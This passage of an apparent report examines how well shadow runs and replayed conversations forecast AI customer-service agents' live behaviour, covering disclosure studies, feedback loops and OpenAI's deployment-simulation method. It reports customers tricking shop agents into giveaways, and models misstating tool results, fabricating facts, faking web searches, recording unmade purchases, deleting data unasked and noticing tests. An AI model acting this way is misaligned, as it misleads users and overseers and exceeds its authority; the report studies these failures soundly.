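The results also cannot separate the effect of the agent's wording from the effect of customers' feelings about machines. Wang and colleagues don't say whether Alibaba told customers that an AI was replying. Some customers seem to have guessed, because Wang and colleagues list doubts about the service provider's identity among the consequences of failed attempts to help. The experiment lasted only 17 days, which left customers little time to learn how to exploit the agent.

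### Telling customers that they face a machine

Disclosure experiments vary what people believe about who they are talking to. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an early field test in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive highly structured sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and was four times more effective than inexperienced ones. Telling customers about the chatbot before the conversation cut purchase rates by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew also considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

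This figure is a poor guide for the shop today. The sales calls were unsolicited, whereas a customer with a cracked kettle has a reason to keep talking. The effect was also weaker among customers with experience of AI, and far more people have it now than in 2019. Telling customers later in the conversation that they were talking to an AI reduced the effect too, but a shop can do this only where the law allows it.

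*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) separated belief from wording more strictly in an experiment that tested disclosures on British participants in late July 2026. A chatbot argued for a policy in a conversation of two to six turns. Each participant saw one of three versions of the disclosure, and the chatbot could not adapt to the version because its server never received that information. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade participants made it less persuasive. A customer service agent usually has no such aim, but the result shows that a label outside the conversation can change how people respond to the same chatbot. A shadow run cannot test a label, because customers have no reason to see one.

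Hiding the agent can also make customers feel more betrayed. *AI-washing* (2025) reports an experiment with about 400 participants, in which feelings of betrayal averaged 5.51 towards a firm that used AI but denied it, 5.06 towards one that used AI and admitted it, and 4.37 towards one that truthfully said it did not use AI. By these averages, moving from no AI to openly used AI produced about 60% of the total increase, and denying its use produced the rest.

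Wording that works for a human may also fail for a machine. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) asked participants to imagine an online chat with an AI representative. They were less satisfied when it made small talk about the flu season before getting to business than when it made none, apparently because they did not expect small talk and found it awkward. The chats were imagined, and the comparison did not include a human making small talk. Still, an agent that learns from workers' transcripts may copy their small talk, and a shadow run would count that as agreement.

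### Reactions that favour the agent

Customers can also respond well to automation. Chen, Liu and Yu cite call-centre research in which AI that spoke to customers reduced complaints, although speech-recognition failures increased complaints and demands for a human. Faster answers are one likely benefit, but a shadow run misses it because customers still wait for the worker's reply.

Both Alibaba experiments shortened chats, but ratings rose when a human sent AI-drafted text and fell when the agent held the conversation. The chats and systems differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that customers objected to the machine itself. But it suggests that the shop can't assume faster replies will make up for things customers dislike about the agent.

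### Less polite, and perhaps less honest

*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages Amazon customers sent to human workers with messages sent to chatbots built on language models. A language model rated the messages from 1 to 5. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The messages did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were. Customers were not randomly assigned to humans or chatbots, so the two groups may have had different problems.

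Blunter messages would matter if the agent misunderstood them. Zhang and Yu trained a small model to identify what customers wanted, using 13,000 messages written to humans, then tested it on 1,357 messages written to chatbots. Adding both terse and elaborate rewrites to the training data improved accuracy by 2.9%. Training on the terse rewrites alone reduced it by 2.6%, even though they resembled the test messages more closely, so terseness alone does not explain the problem. Rewriting the test messages in the style customers use with humans also reduced accuracy, by 1.9%.

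These effects are fairly small, and larger models may handle blunt messages better. The shop could lose more money if customers are less honest with the agent. The kettle agent relies partly on what customers tell it to decide whether to pay, and some may send a photo of damage they caused themselves.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people were more likely to cheat when dealing with a machine than with a human, whether or not the machine had human-like features. People who intended to cheat also tended to prefer the machine. Researchers mainly attribute this to people caring less about how they look to a machine and sensing that machines have less agency. But when a machine checks claims, people might cheat less than they would with a human, because they may think it is better at spotting lies.

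The shop's customers might therefore be either more or less honest with the agent than with the workers. If they made more false claims, the shop would pay out more even if the agent applied the same rules as the workers. Shadow cases would understate this cost because the customers in them made their claims to a person.

### Customers who learn what the agent will grant

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) documents what can happen when customers have months to experiment. Anthropic, an AI company, worked with the testing company Andon Labs to let a version of its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and used a workplace chat system to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

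In the first phase, Anthropic found that employees talked the agent into issuing numerous discount codes. Many other customers then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. The agent gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes for less than they had cost. One employee questioned why it offered a 25% staff discount when almost all its customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

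Customers can't learn from a shadow run that the agent makes concessions, because those concessions never reach them. Suppose 1% of the kettle shop's customers ask for a discount they are not entitled to, and the agent would agree 30% of the time. The shadow log would show an unjustified discount in 0.3% of cases, which looks harmless. If word spread after launch and 20% of customers asked, the figure would be 6%. The log gives some evidence of how often the agent would agree, since some customers make the same request to a worker, but it cannot show how many will ask after launch.

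The problem is worse when customers keep asking. If each request has an independent 30% chance of success, a customer who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting the discount at least once. In a shadow run, the customer may stop asking after the worker's first refusal.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude and gave the agent customer records, constant access to each item's cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and considered this requirement among the most effective changes. Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared.

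It was less impressed with a second AI agent that it had added as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after that and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Measuring only discounts would have made the problem look nearly solved. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

Customers also changed their behavior during the second phase. Anthropic reports that employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One persuaded the agent that a colleague had been elected the real chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a change in what customers tried rather than a better agent. Anthropic later gave the agent a new group of customers, journalists at The Wall Street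 Journal, who talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

*Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes seven vending machines run by AI agents, mostly at AI companies, with more than 500 users. Customers at each location usually tried to trick the agent several times a day, more than they would at most shops, and Andon Labs acknowledges that this may make the test less realistic. The losses could still be large. One agent offered $50 of credit for $1, sold a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that same credit.

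A later agent from Andon Labs resisted manipulation better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break it before a conference. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff, and it refused to buy firearms or marijuana. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

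Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, advised large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. The copy could reveal muddled orders if it received as many requests as the real business. It would be a much weaker test of manipulation, because customers who don't know the agent exists have no reason to forge a letter to it.

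## Which feedback loops start only when the agent handles real work?

An agent that goes live changes which cases reach the shop the following week, how much time workers have for them, and what the company's records contain when someone next opens them. These changes don't happen during a shadow run, because workers still handle every case.

In an illustrative case, these effects nearly halve the predicted reduction in staff work. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 calls a week, and a shadow run suggests that the agent can close 3,000 of them, which would cut staff work by 30%. If a fifth of those 3,000 callers ring staff anyway, staff take 7,600 calls instead of 7,000. If those 7,600 calls also take 10% longer on average than calls used to, they are as much work as 8,360 of the old ones, and staff work falls by only 16%.

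| Share of the 3,000 who ring staff anyway | Staff calls no longer than before | 10% longer | 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30% | −23% | −16% |
| A fifth | −24% | −16% | −9% |
| Two fifths | −18% | −10% | −2% |

### Longer calls for staff

An agent usually closes the easier cases, which leaves staff with harder ones. The shop can predict this effect from its own records, because the shadow log shows which calls the agent could have closed and the phone system records how long each call took. Suppose the average call lasts 6 minutes, but workers averaged only 4.6 minutes on the calls the agent could have closed. The other 7,000 calls must then average 6.6 minutes, which is 10% longer than the overall average. Forecasting savings in minutes instead of calls would alone lower the forecast from 30% to 23%.

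Other causes of longer calls appear only after launch. If the agent fails to help a customer, the customer may have to explain the problem again, and the worker who takes the call has to find out what the agent promised.

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported on phone calls to the tax authority, HMRC, in *Customer service* (2024). HMRC moved customers to online accounts and an app, not to an AI agent. Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, the number of calls its advisers answered fell by 22%, but the average call took 21% longer, so the total time advisers spent on calls fell by only 6%.

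Calls may have become longer partly because simple queries moved online. The National Audit Office also lists less efficient handling, more complicated tax affairs, and customers who raise more issues once they get through. The fall in answered calls was partly due to HMRC restricting its phone service. About a quarter of calls ended after a recorded message that pointed callers to other services. The figures show that work can fall much more slowly than the number of calls, but a shop can't predict from them what to expect from an agent.

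### Repeat contacts and new demand

Customers with unsolved problems come back. If each contact leads to another with probability r, a problem takes 1/(1 − r) contacts on average. Raising r from 10% to 15% increases that average from 1.11 to 1.18, so the same number of problems produces 6% more contacts. A shadow run can measure r only for the workers, because customers receive only the workers' answers. If the agent proposes a wrong answer that would have made the customer call again, the worker's correct answer prevents that call.

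HMRC estimated that *failure demand* rose from 65% of its calls in 2018–19 to 72% in 2023–24. These are calls caused by its own errors and delays, by customers chasing progress, or by customers' mistakes. The rise doesn't prove that online services created more such calls, since the share would rise anyway as simple queries moved online. More direct evidence comes from a 2022 survey, in which 69% of people who had used both the phone and online services had phoned because they could not resolve their issue online.

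An easier channel can also attract requests that nobody would have made before. A customer who wouldn't wait on hold about a scratched kettle lid might well message an agent about it. Use of HMRC's online accounts and app rose from 62 million visits in 2016–17 to 199 million in 2022–23. Its phone lines received 38 million calls that year, so most of the extra online visits probably did not replace calls. Many were quick checks that cost HMRC almost nothing. Extra requests to a shop's agent would cost more if some ended in refunds or reached staff. In the illustrative example, a 20% increase in contacts of every kind would cancel the 16% saving.

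### When one case affects another

*Interference* occurs when the way one case is handled affects the outcome of another. Two customers who want the last kettle in stock interfere with each other, as do callers in the same queue. Interference can also be helpful. At Alibaba, ratings rose slightly in chats that the agent was not involved in.

In a queue, a small change in work can cause a large change in waiting time. In the simplest textbook model, with one worker and random arrivals and call lengths, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the length of an average call, where ρ is the share of time the worker is busy. At 90% busy, callers wait an average of 9 call lengths. With 5% more work, they wait about 17. Some then hang up and redial, which adds calls. The loop can also help the shop. If the agent removes 10% of the work, the wait falls to about 4 call lengths, and fewer people redial.

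With interference, a case's result depends on the actions in all n cases, so we have to write it as Y(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ). The usual notation, Y(a) for the result under action a, assumes that the result depends only on what happens in that case. Off-policy evaluation reweights the workers' cases one at a time, but every one of those cases took place while workers were handling all the others. Reweighting therefore can't show what the same case would have been like with a shorter queue.

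### Cases that depend on the policy

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes models that change the cases they later receive. In its example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model, or in the shop for the agent's policy. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from deploying θ, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss when θ handles case z. The *performative risk* of θ is its average loss on the cases that it brings about itself:

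PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later review with the same main title, split this into two parts. Write φ for the policy now in use, which in the shop is the workers', and Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on cases from D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the agent's loss on the cases that arrive while workers are in charge. The bracket is the change caused by deploying the agent. In the earlier discount example, the first term is 0.3%, and the bracket adds 5.7 percentage points once word has spread. A shadow run provides evidence only about the first term, and even that evidence is incomplete when a case has several steps.

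One could try to avoid the problem by treating the whole shop as a single long case whose state includes the queue, the stock and the customers' expectations. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative problem can be written as a reinforcement learning problem in this way. Off-policy evaluation would then apply in principle, but it needs many recorded trajectories, and the shop has only one.

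### A model that its own results confirm

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the cases that the stable model's own deployment produces. Retraining on those cases would give the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. A different model might still do better if deployed, since it would produce different cases.

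van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical medical example. A hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only patients with good predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help.

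Suppose half the patients have one kind of tumour and half have the other, and the hospital treats those whose predicted survival is above 50%. The survival figures are invented.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | All patients | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with everyone treated | 60% survive | 40% survive | 50% survive | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% survive | 20% survive | 40% survive | 0.71 |

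The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before because its use has made the prediction come true. Retraining would lower the prediction for fast-growing tumours from 40% to 20%, and the hospital would keep withholding treatment, so retraining again would leave the prediction at 20%.

It even has a low performative risk if the loss is prediction error. The average squared error falls from 0.24 before deployment to 0.20 after retraining, even though survival drops by ten percentage points. A shop should therefore define the loss as the cost or harm of a case, not as the error in a forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that even excellent accuracy on past records does not guarantee that a policy based on the model will help.

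A correct warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent the problem, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A hospital that judged the model on accuracy might then withdraw it even though its warnings had helped patients.

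Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards around a single minimum) and if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the cases. The distance to the stable model then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. If the distance halves each time, five rounds remove 97% of it. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A language model's training loss isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover most agents. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same cases, but this isn't true if customers spend months learning what the agent will grant.

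### The agent's own entries

An agent can create a feedback loop without any retraining, because it writes some of the records it later reads. Suppose it wrongly notes that a customer broke her kettle herself. When she complains about a toaster the following month, the agent reads the note and asks for more proof. If the agent adds an error to the customer's file in 2% of contacts and nobody corrects these errors, about 10% of customers who have contacted the shop five times will have at least one. In a shadow run, the agent reads only what workers and their systems wrote, so this loop cannot start.

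If the shop does retrain the agent, the damage can grow. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model used to decide which patients are eligible for a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. It predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The cut-off is 10%, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After the model is retrained on such cases, its prediction falls to 0%.

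A shop could do something similar by putting complaints without photos in a slow queue. Those customers would call repeatedly to ask what was happening, and the shop would then record more work for complaints without photos.

### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found it hard to base a staffing decision on a claimed fall in calls. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the staff union said an AI voice bot went live on the bank's customer enquiries line in June. The bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to specialists where appropriate. Because it was live rather than in shadow, the bank could in principle observe its effects on callers and staff.

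In July, the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. Lee, in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, reports that the bank credited the bot with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. But the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime, and team leaders answering phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

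The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised. It told the Australian technology publication Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The Finance Sector Union reports that the bank admitted management had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months.

No published data show that the bot caused the rise in calls. The two accounts could also both be true. If calls would have risen by 5,000 a week without the bot but rose by 3,000 with it, the bot prevented 2,000 calls a week, and staff were still busier than before.

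The claimed saving of 2,000 calls a week was also small for a bank of this size. Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, puts the bank's phone traffic at about 50,000 calls a day. The saving would be less than 1% of that traffic, though the two figures may not cover the same phone lines or period. Normal variation in call volume could hide a drop that small or produce one by itself.

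The bank has kept expanding its customer service AI. It reports that about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. Tarre doesn't report how the bank classifies a customer who phones the next day about the same problem, and forecasting staff work would require that information.

The National Audit Office advised HMRC to give new services time to become established, learn what difference they make, and reduce staff only once the benefits are demonstrated. The Commonwealth Bank announced its staff cuts within two months of the bot's launch.

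### How large are the loops?

Other loops may be smaller than these. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tests how well language models predict feedback effects in simulated bank contact centres. In the simulation, calls arrive at random at rates that vary by the hour, and callers hang up when their patience runs out. Those who hang up may redial, and those who get through may ring again later. Siddiqui and Perera estimated these patterns from one bank's call records from early 1999. The simulator then reproduced the overall results for later months at that bank and for a second bank in 2001–2003.

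These records predate AI voice agents, so Siddiqui and Perera had to assume what such an agent would do. In their model, it resolves between 14% and 36% of calls without staff. Calls it cannot resolve take staff up to 90 seconds longer, and the chance of a repeat contact changes.

Ten language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read management reports from 14 fictional banks and forecast the effects of several changes. On average, every model correctly predicted that a voice agent would increase repeat contacts. But their average forecasts ranged from 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, about five times the simulated increase of 0.10.

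The models also overestimated benefits. They predicted that offering to call customers back would shorten the average wait by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in the simulation. The fivefold error therefore doesn't look like a bias against voice agents in particular. Siddiqui and Perera suggest that inflated claims in the vendor materials they gave the models may be responsible. They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that it explains the overestimated benefits better than the overestimated rise in repeat contacts.

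For a shop with 10,000 calls a week, that is the difference between roughly 10 and 50 extra repeat contacts. The 600 callers in the example are a broader group because they include people who turn to staff straight away, whose calls Siddiqui and Perera would count as unresolved by the agent. But the 600 figure was also a guess, and a manager who used it as a forecast could be as wrong as the language models were.

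The simulated 0.10 depends on an assumed change in the chance of a repeat contact, and comparing the simulator with old call records can't check that assumption. The simulator also leaves out two of the loops described above. Its voice agent is no more likely to resolve short calls than long ones, so it doesn't leave staff with the harder cases, and it attracts no new requests.

Siddiqui and Perera also had language models forecast 33 real organisational changes, a third of them in contact centres. Twelve models ranked similarly by forecasting skill in the simulation and on the real changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This supports using the simulation to compare forecasters, but a model can rank first in both settings even if the simulated effects are several times too small.

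## How well has replaying recorded conversations forecast a model's behaviour after release?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has compared forecasts from recorded conversations with what its models did after release. Its method, *deployment simulation*, resembles a shadow run that puts the agent back on the worker's history, except that an older ChatGPT model takes the worker's place. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that the method usually predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become much more or much less common. But its estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

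### One new reply per conversation

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a uniform sample of user messages from the old model's recent traffic. For each message they keep the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discard everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
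4. A language model with fixed instructions grades every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of its live rate.
5. After release, the same grader scores the new model's live replies.

The same grader produces the figures from before and after release, so its strictness or leniency affects both. However, neither figure includes faults that the grader cannot detect.

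The data were about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast the behaviour of the last three models using conversation prefixes from earlier ones. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content such as harassment and deception such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They left out business accounts, coding sessions, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, so the sample would not have included a shop's customer service agent built on these models.

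### Predicting the direction of change

For comparison, Williams and colleagues used an existing OpenAI test consisting of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases.

| Change in the live rate | Replay predicted the direction | Challenging prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
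| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts in the first row were ties, because none of the models produced extremist content on those prompts and the test could not show a change in either direction. Without these three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Replay also covers faults that nobody has built a special test for. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

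Williams and colleagues predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common by comparing the old and new models' simulated rates, so a bias that affects both models equally cancels out. A forecast can therefore get the direction of a change right even when it gets the size wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies in simulation but from 32.0 to 70.4 in live use.

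### Predicting the rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. Across all 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

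The correlation is a poor measure of how well replay detects change, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4, presenting facts as true despite having reason to doubt them was about 150 times as common as remarking in its reasoning that it was being tested. Any forecast that gets the order of frequency roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's live rates.

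The two methods fail on different faults, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted almost exactly that false statements about tools would triple. But it underestimated the rate of *calculator hacking* 21-fold. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast implied that this fault would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

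Williams and colleagues preregistered a test of whether replay would forecast better than assuming unchanged rates. The test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the live counts, averaged over the 20 categories. Replay's average score was slightly worse, so the test did not show that replay forecasts better (p = 0.66). Replay had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less, and nobody knows for certain before release which rates will change. When a rate changes little, the old rate is already a good forecast and replay adds errors of its own.

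The forecasts behind these results also date from after GPT-5.4's release. The team filed a first set in March 2026, before the release, but it did not significantly beat either the old rates or the challenging prompts. The team then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts in April, before looking at the live results. These beat the challenging prompts, but the team later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured replay. The advantage over the challenging prompts then shrank (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation.

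### New and rare faults

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that the automated audit would have found it in that model's simulated replies before release, even though the older model's conversations did not contain it. They ran this check after the release, on one fairly common fault, so the result is limited evidence that an audit would catch the next one.

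Detecting rare faults requires very large samples. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A shop with a much smaller sample of 10,000 shadow cases would have a 61% chance of never seeing a fault that affects 1 case in 20,000.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the old model's prefixes differ from those the new model will meet, or because the test environment differs from the live one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live traffic. If we call the result the own-prefix rate, then

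forecast / live rate = (forecast / own-prefix rate) × (own-prefix rate / live rate)

The two terms of the first ratio on the right differ only in their prefixes, and the second ratio compares the test environment with the live one. If one ratio is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of it, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight (21 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 8). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this.

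This result is encouraging for shadow evaluation because the old model's conversations were a fairly good substitute for the new model's own, even though the live measurement began a week after release, when users had had some time to adapt. Typical rates also varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of that. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent prefixes available.

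Prefixes from a different population work less well. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found much larger errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour closest to agent work, such as false reports about tools. It put the difference at about 37-fold. That figure is hard to reconcile with the study's average error of 3.6-fold across the eight categories that include those six, but a second measure also showed a significant difference.

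In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, though they give no details. This is plausible, because they were forecasting faults in single replies and the recorded prefixes already included long conversations. Later turns may still matter for forecasting how a case ends.

### A tool simulator for coding agents

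A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and many of them read or change files and services outside the conversation. A recorded session contains no results for calls that only the new model makes. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model supply the results. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent.

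They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated call gets the recorded result and a similar call gets a plausible variation on it
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, GPT-5.4 had to pick the real continuation of a session from a pair, one real and one simulated. Without the extra help, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

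Even if a judge mistakes a simulation for live use, the agent may not behave the same way in both. But GPT-5.4 misbehaved at about the same rates in simulated versions of its own sessions as in the real ones. A recorded session becomes less useful the further the new model departs from it.

Simulations in later tests were somewhat less convincing. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version passed for real 42% of the time in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and 42.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This may just be because the newer judge is better at spotting simulations.

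### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in live use. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem in chat. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from live traffic, it labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional test items.

Models may recognise a test more often when its tools are simulated. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, against 0.76% in the original sessions. However, other models produced those sessions, and Astra may mention tests more often than other models, since GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 2.8% of the same simulated tasks. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that such remarks tend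 to follow tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it. These surprises also occur in live use.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept using the method and lists it among its measures of alignment in *How we measure alignment* (2026), but there is little later evidence on its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts afterwards because it had since changed the simulation too much.

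OpenAI compared one forecast about coding agents with live use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model. However, some of the replayed conversations came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the old model's records.

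For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation covered 54,218 coding tasks and flagged 34 such actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published these counts on the day of release, before it could compare them with Astra's behaviour in wider use.

No independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026. Outsiders can replay public conversations, but they need OpenAI's private data to check the forecasts against live rates.

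### From one ChatGPT model to the next, and from a worker to an agent

The study weakens one objection to shadow evaluation, that the results are meaningless because the model being tested did not produce the earlier turns of the conversation. For faults that a grader can recognise in the reply itself, such as an invented delivery date, a shop could reasonably use a shadow run to look for large problems. It would have to allow for estimates that are off by a factor of two or three, and occasionally by much more.

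The old and new models in the study were closely related, though, and users knew before and after each release that they were talking to ChatGPT. A shop that replaces workers with an agent changes both who writes the messages and who customers think they are dealing with. The 2.5-fold limit on errors from the prefixes comes from a much smaller change.

A rate per reply also doesn't determine a rate per case. GPT-5.4 presented fabricated facts in 0.32% of its replies. If every case had 20 replies at that average rate, the share of cases with at least one fabrication could be anywhere from 0.32%, if every reply in the affected cases contained one, to 6.4%, if no case had more than one such reply. Williams and colleagues also didn't measure whether users achieved their goals. Forecasting that for a shop would require simulated customers as well as simulated tools.

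The method suits a shop that wants to replace a live agent with another. The shop could first run its current agent on replays of that agent's recent cases and compare the results with its live record, which would show how much error the test environment adds. A shop launching its first agent can't run this check because it has no live record to compare with the simulation.

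## Can simulated customers and systems supply the missing outcomes?

A simulation can continue a case from the point where the agent's actions diverge from the worker's. A language model plays the customer, and a copy of the company's software, or another model, stands in for its systems. Every case then gets an outcome, but experiments with real people suggest that most simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. A company can also train a simulator on its own records or ask experts what would have happened, but both methods have their own errors.

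### Continuing the kettle case

The tester restores the case as it stood when the customer first wrote, with the same order record and stock. The agent sends its request for a photo to a *user simulator*, a language model instructed to play the customer. The instructions might include that her kettle arrived cracked, that she paid with a gift card, and that she needs a kettle by Friday. The simulator replies with a photo, and the agent orders a refund. A working copy of the payment software rejects the refund because of the gift card, so the agent has to find another solution. The run ends when the simulated customer is satisfied, gives up or reaches a limit on messages. The agent and the simulator both vary from run to run, so the tester repeats the run many times. The average cost estimates Y(photo) under the agent's whole policy.

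A copy of the shop's software can reproduce the refund's rejection, because the shop knows its own payment rules. Where no copy exists, a language model can invent the tool results, as in OpenAI's tests of coding agents. The customer is harder to reproduce, because the tester has to make up facts such as how patient she was and whether she dropped the kettle herself.

Suppose the agent resolves 95% of cases where the customer sends a clear photo and 40% of the others. If 95% of simulated customers send a clear photo, the agent will resolve about 92% of simulated cases. If only 70% of real customers send one, it will resolve about 79% of real cases.

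### Real people in place of simulated customers

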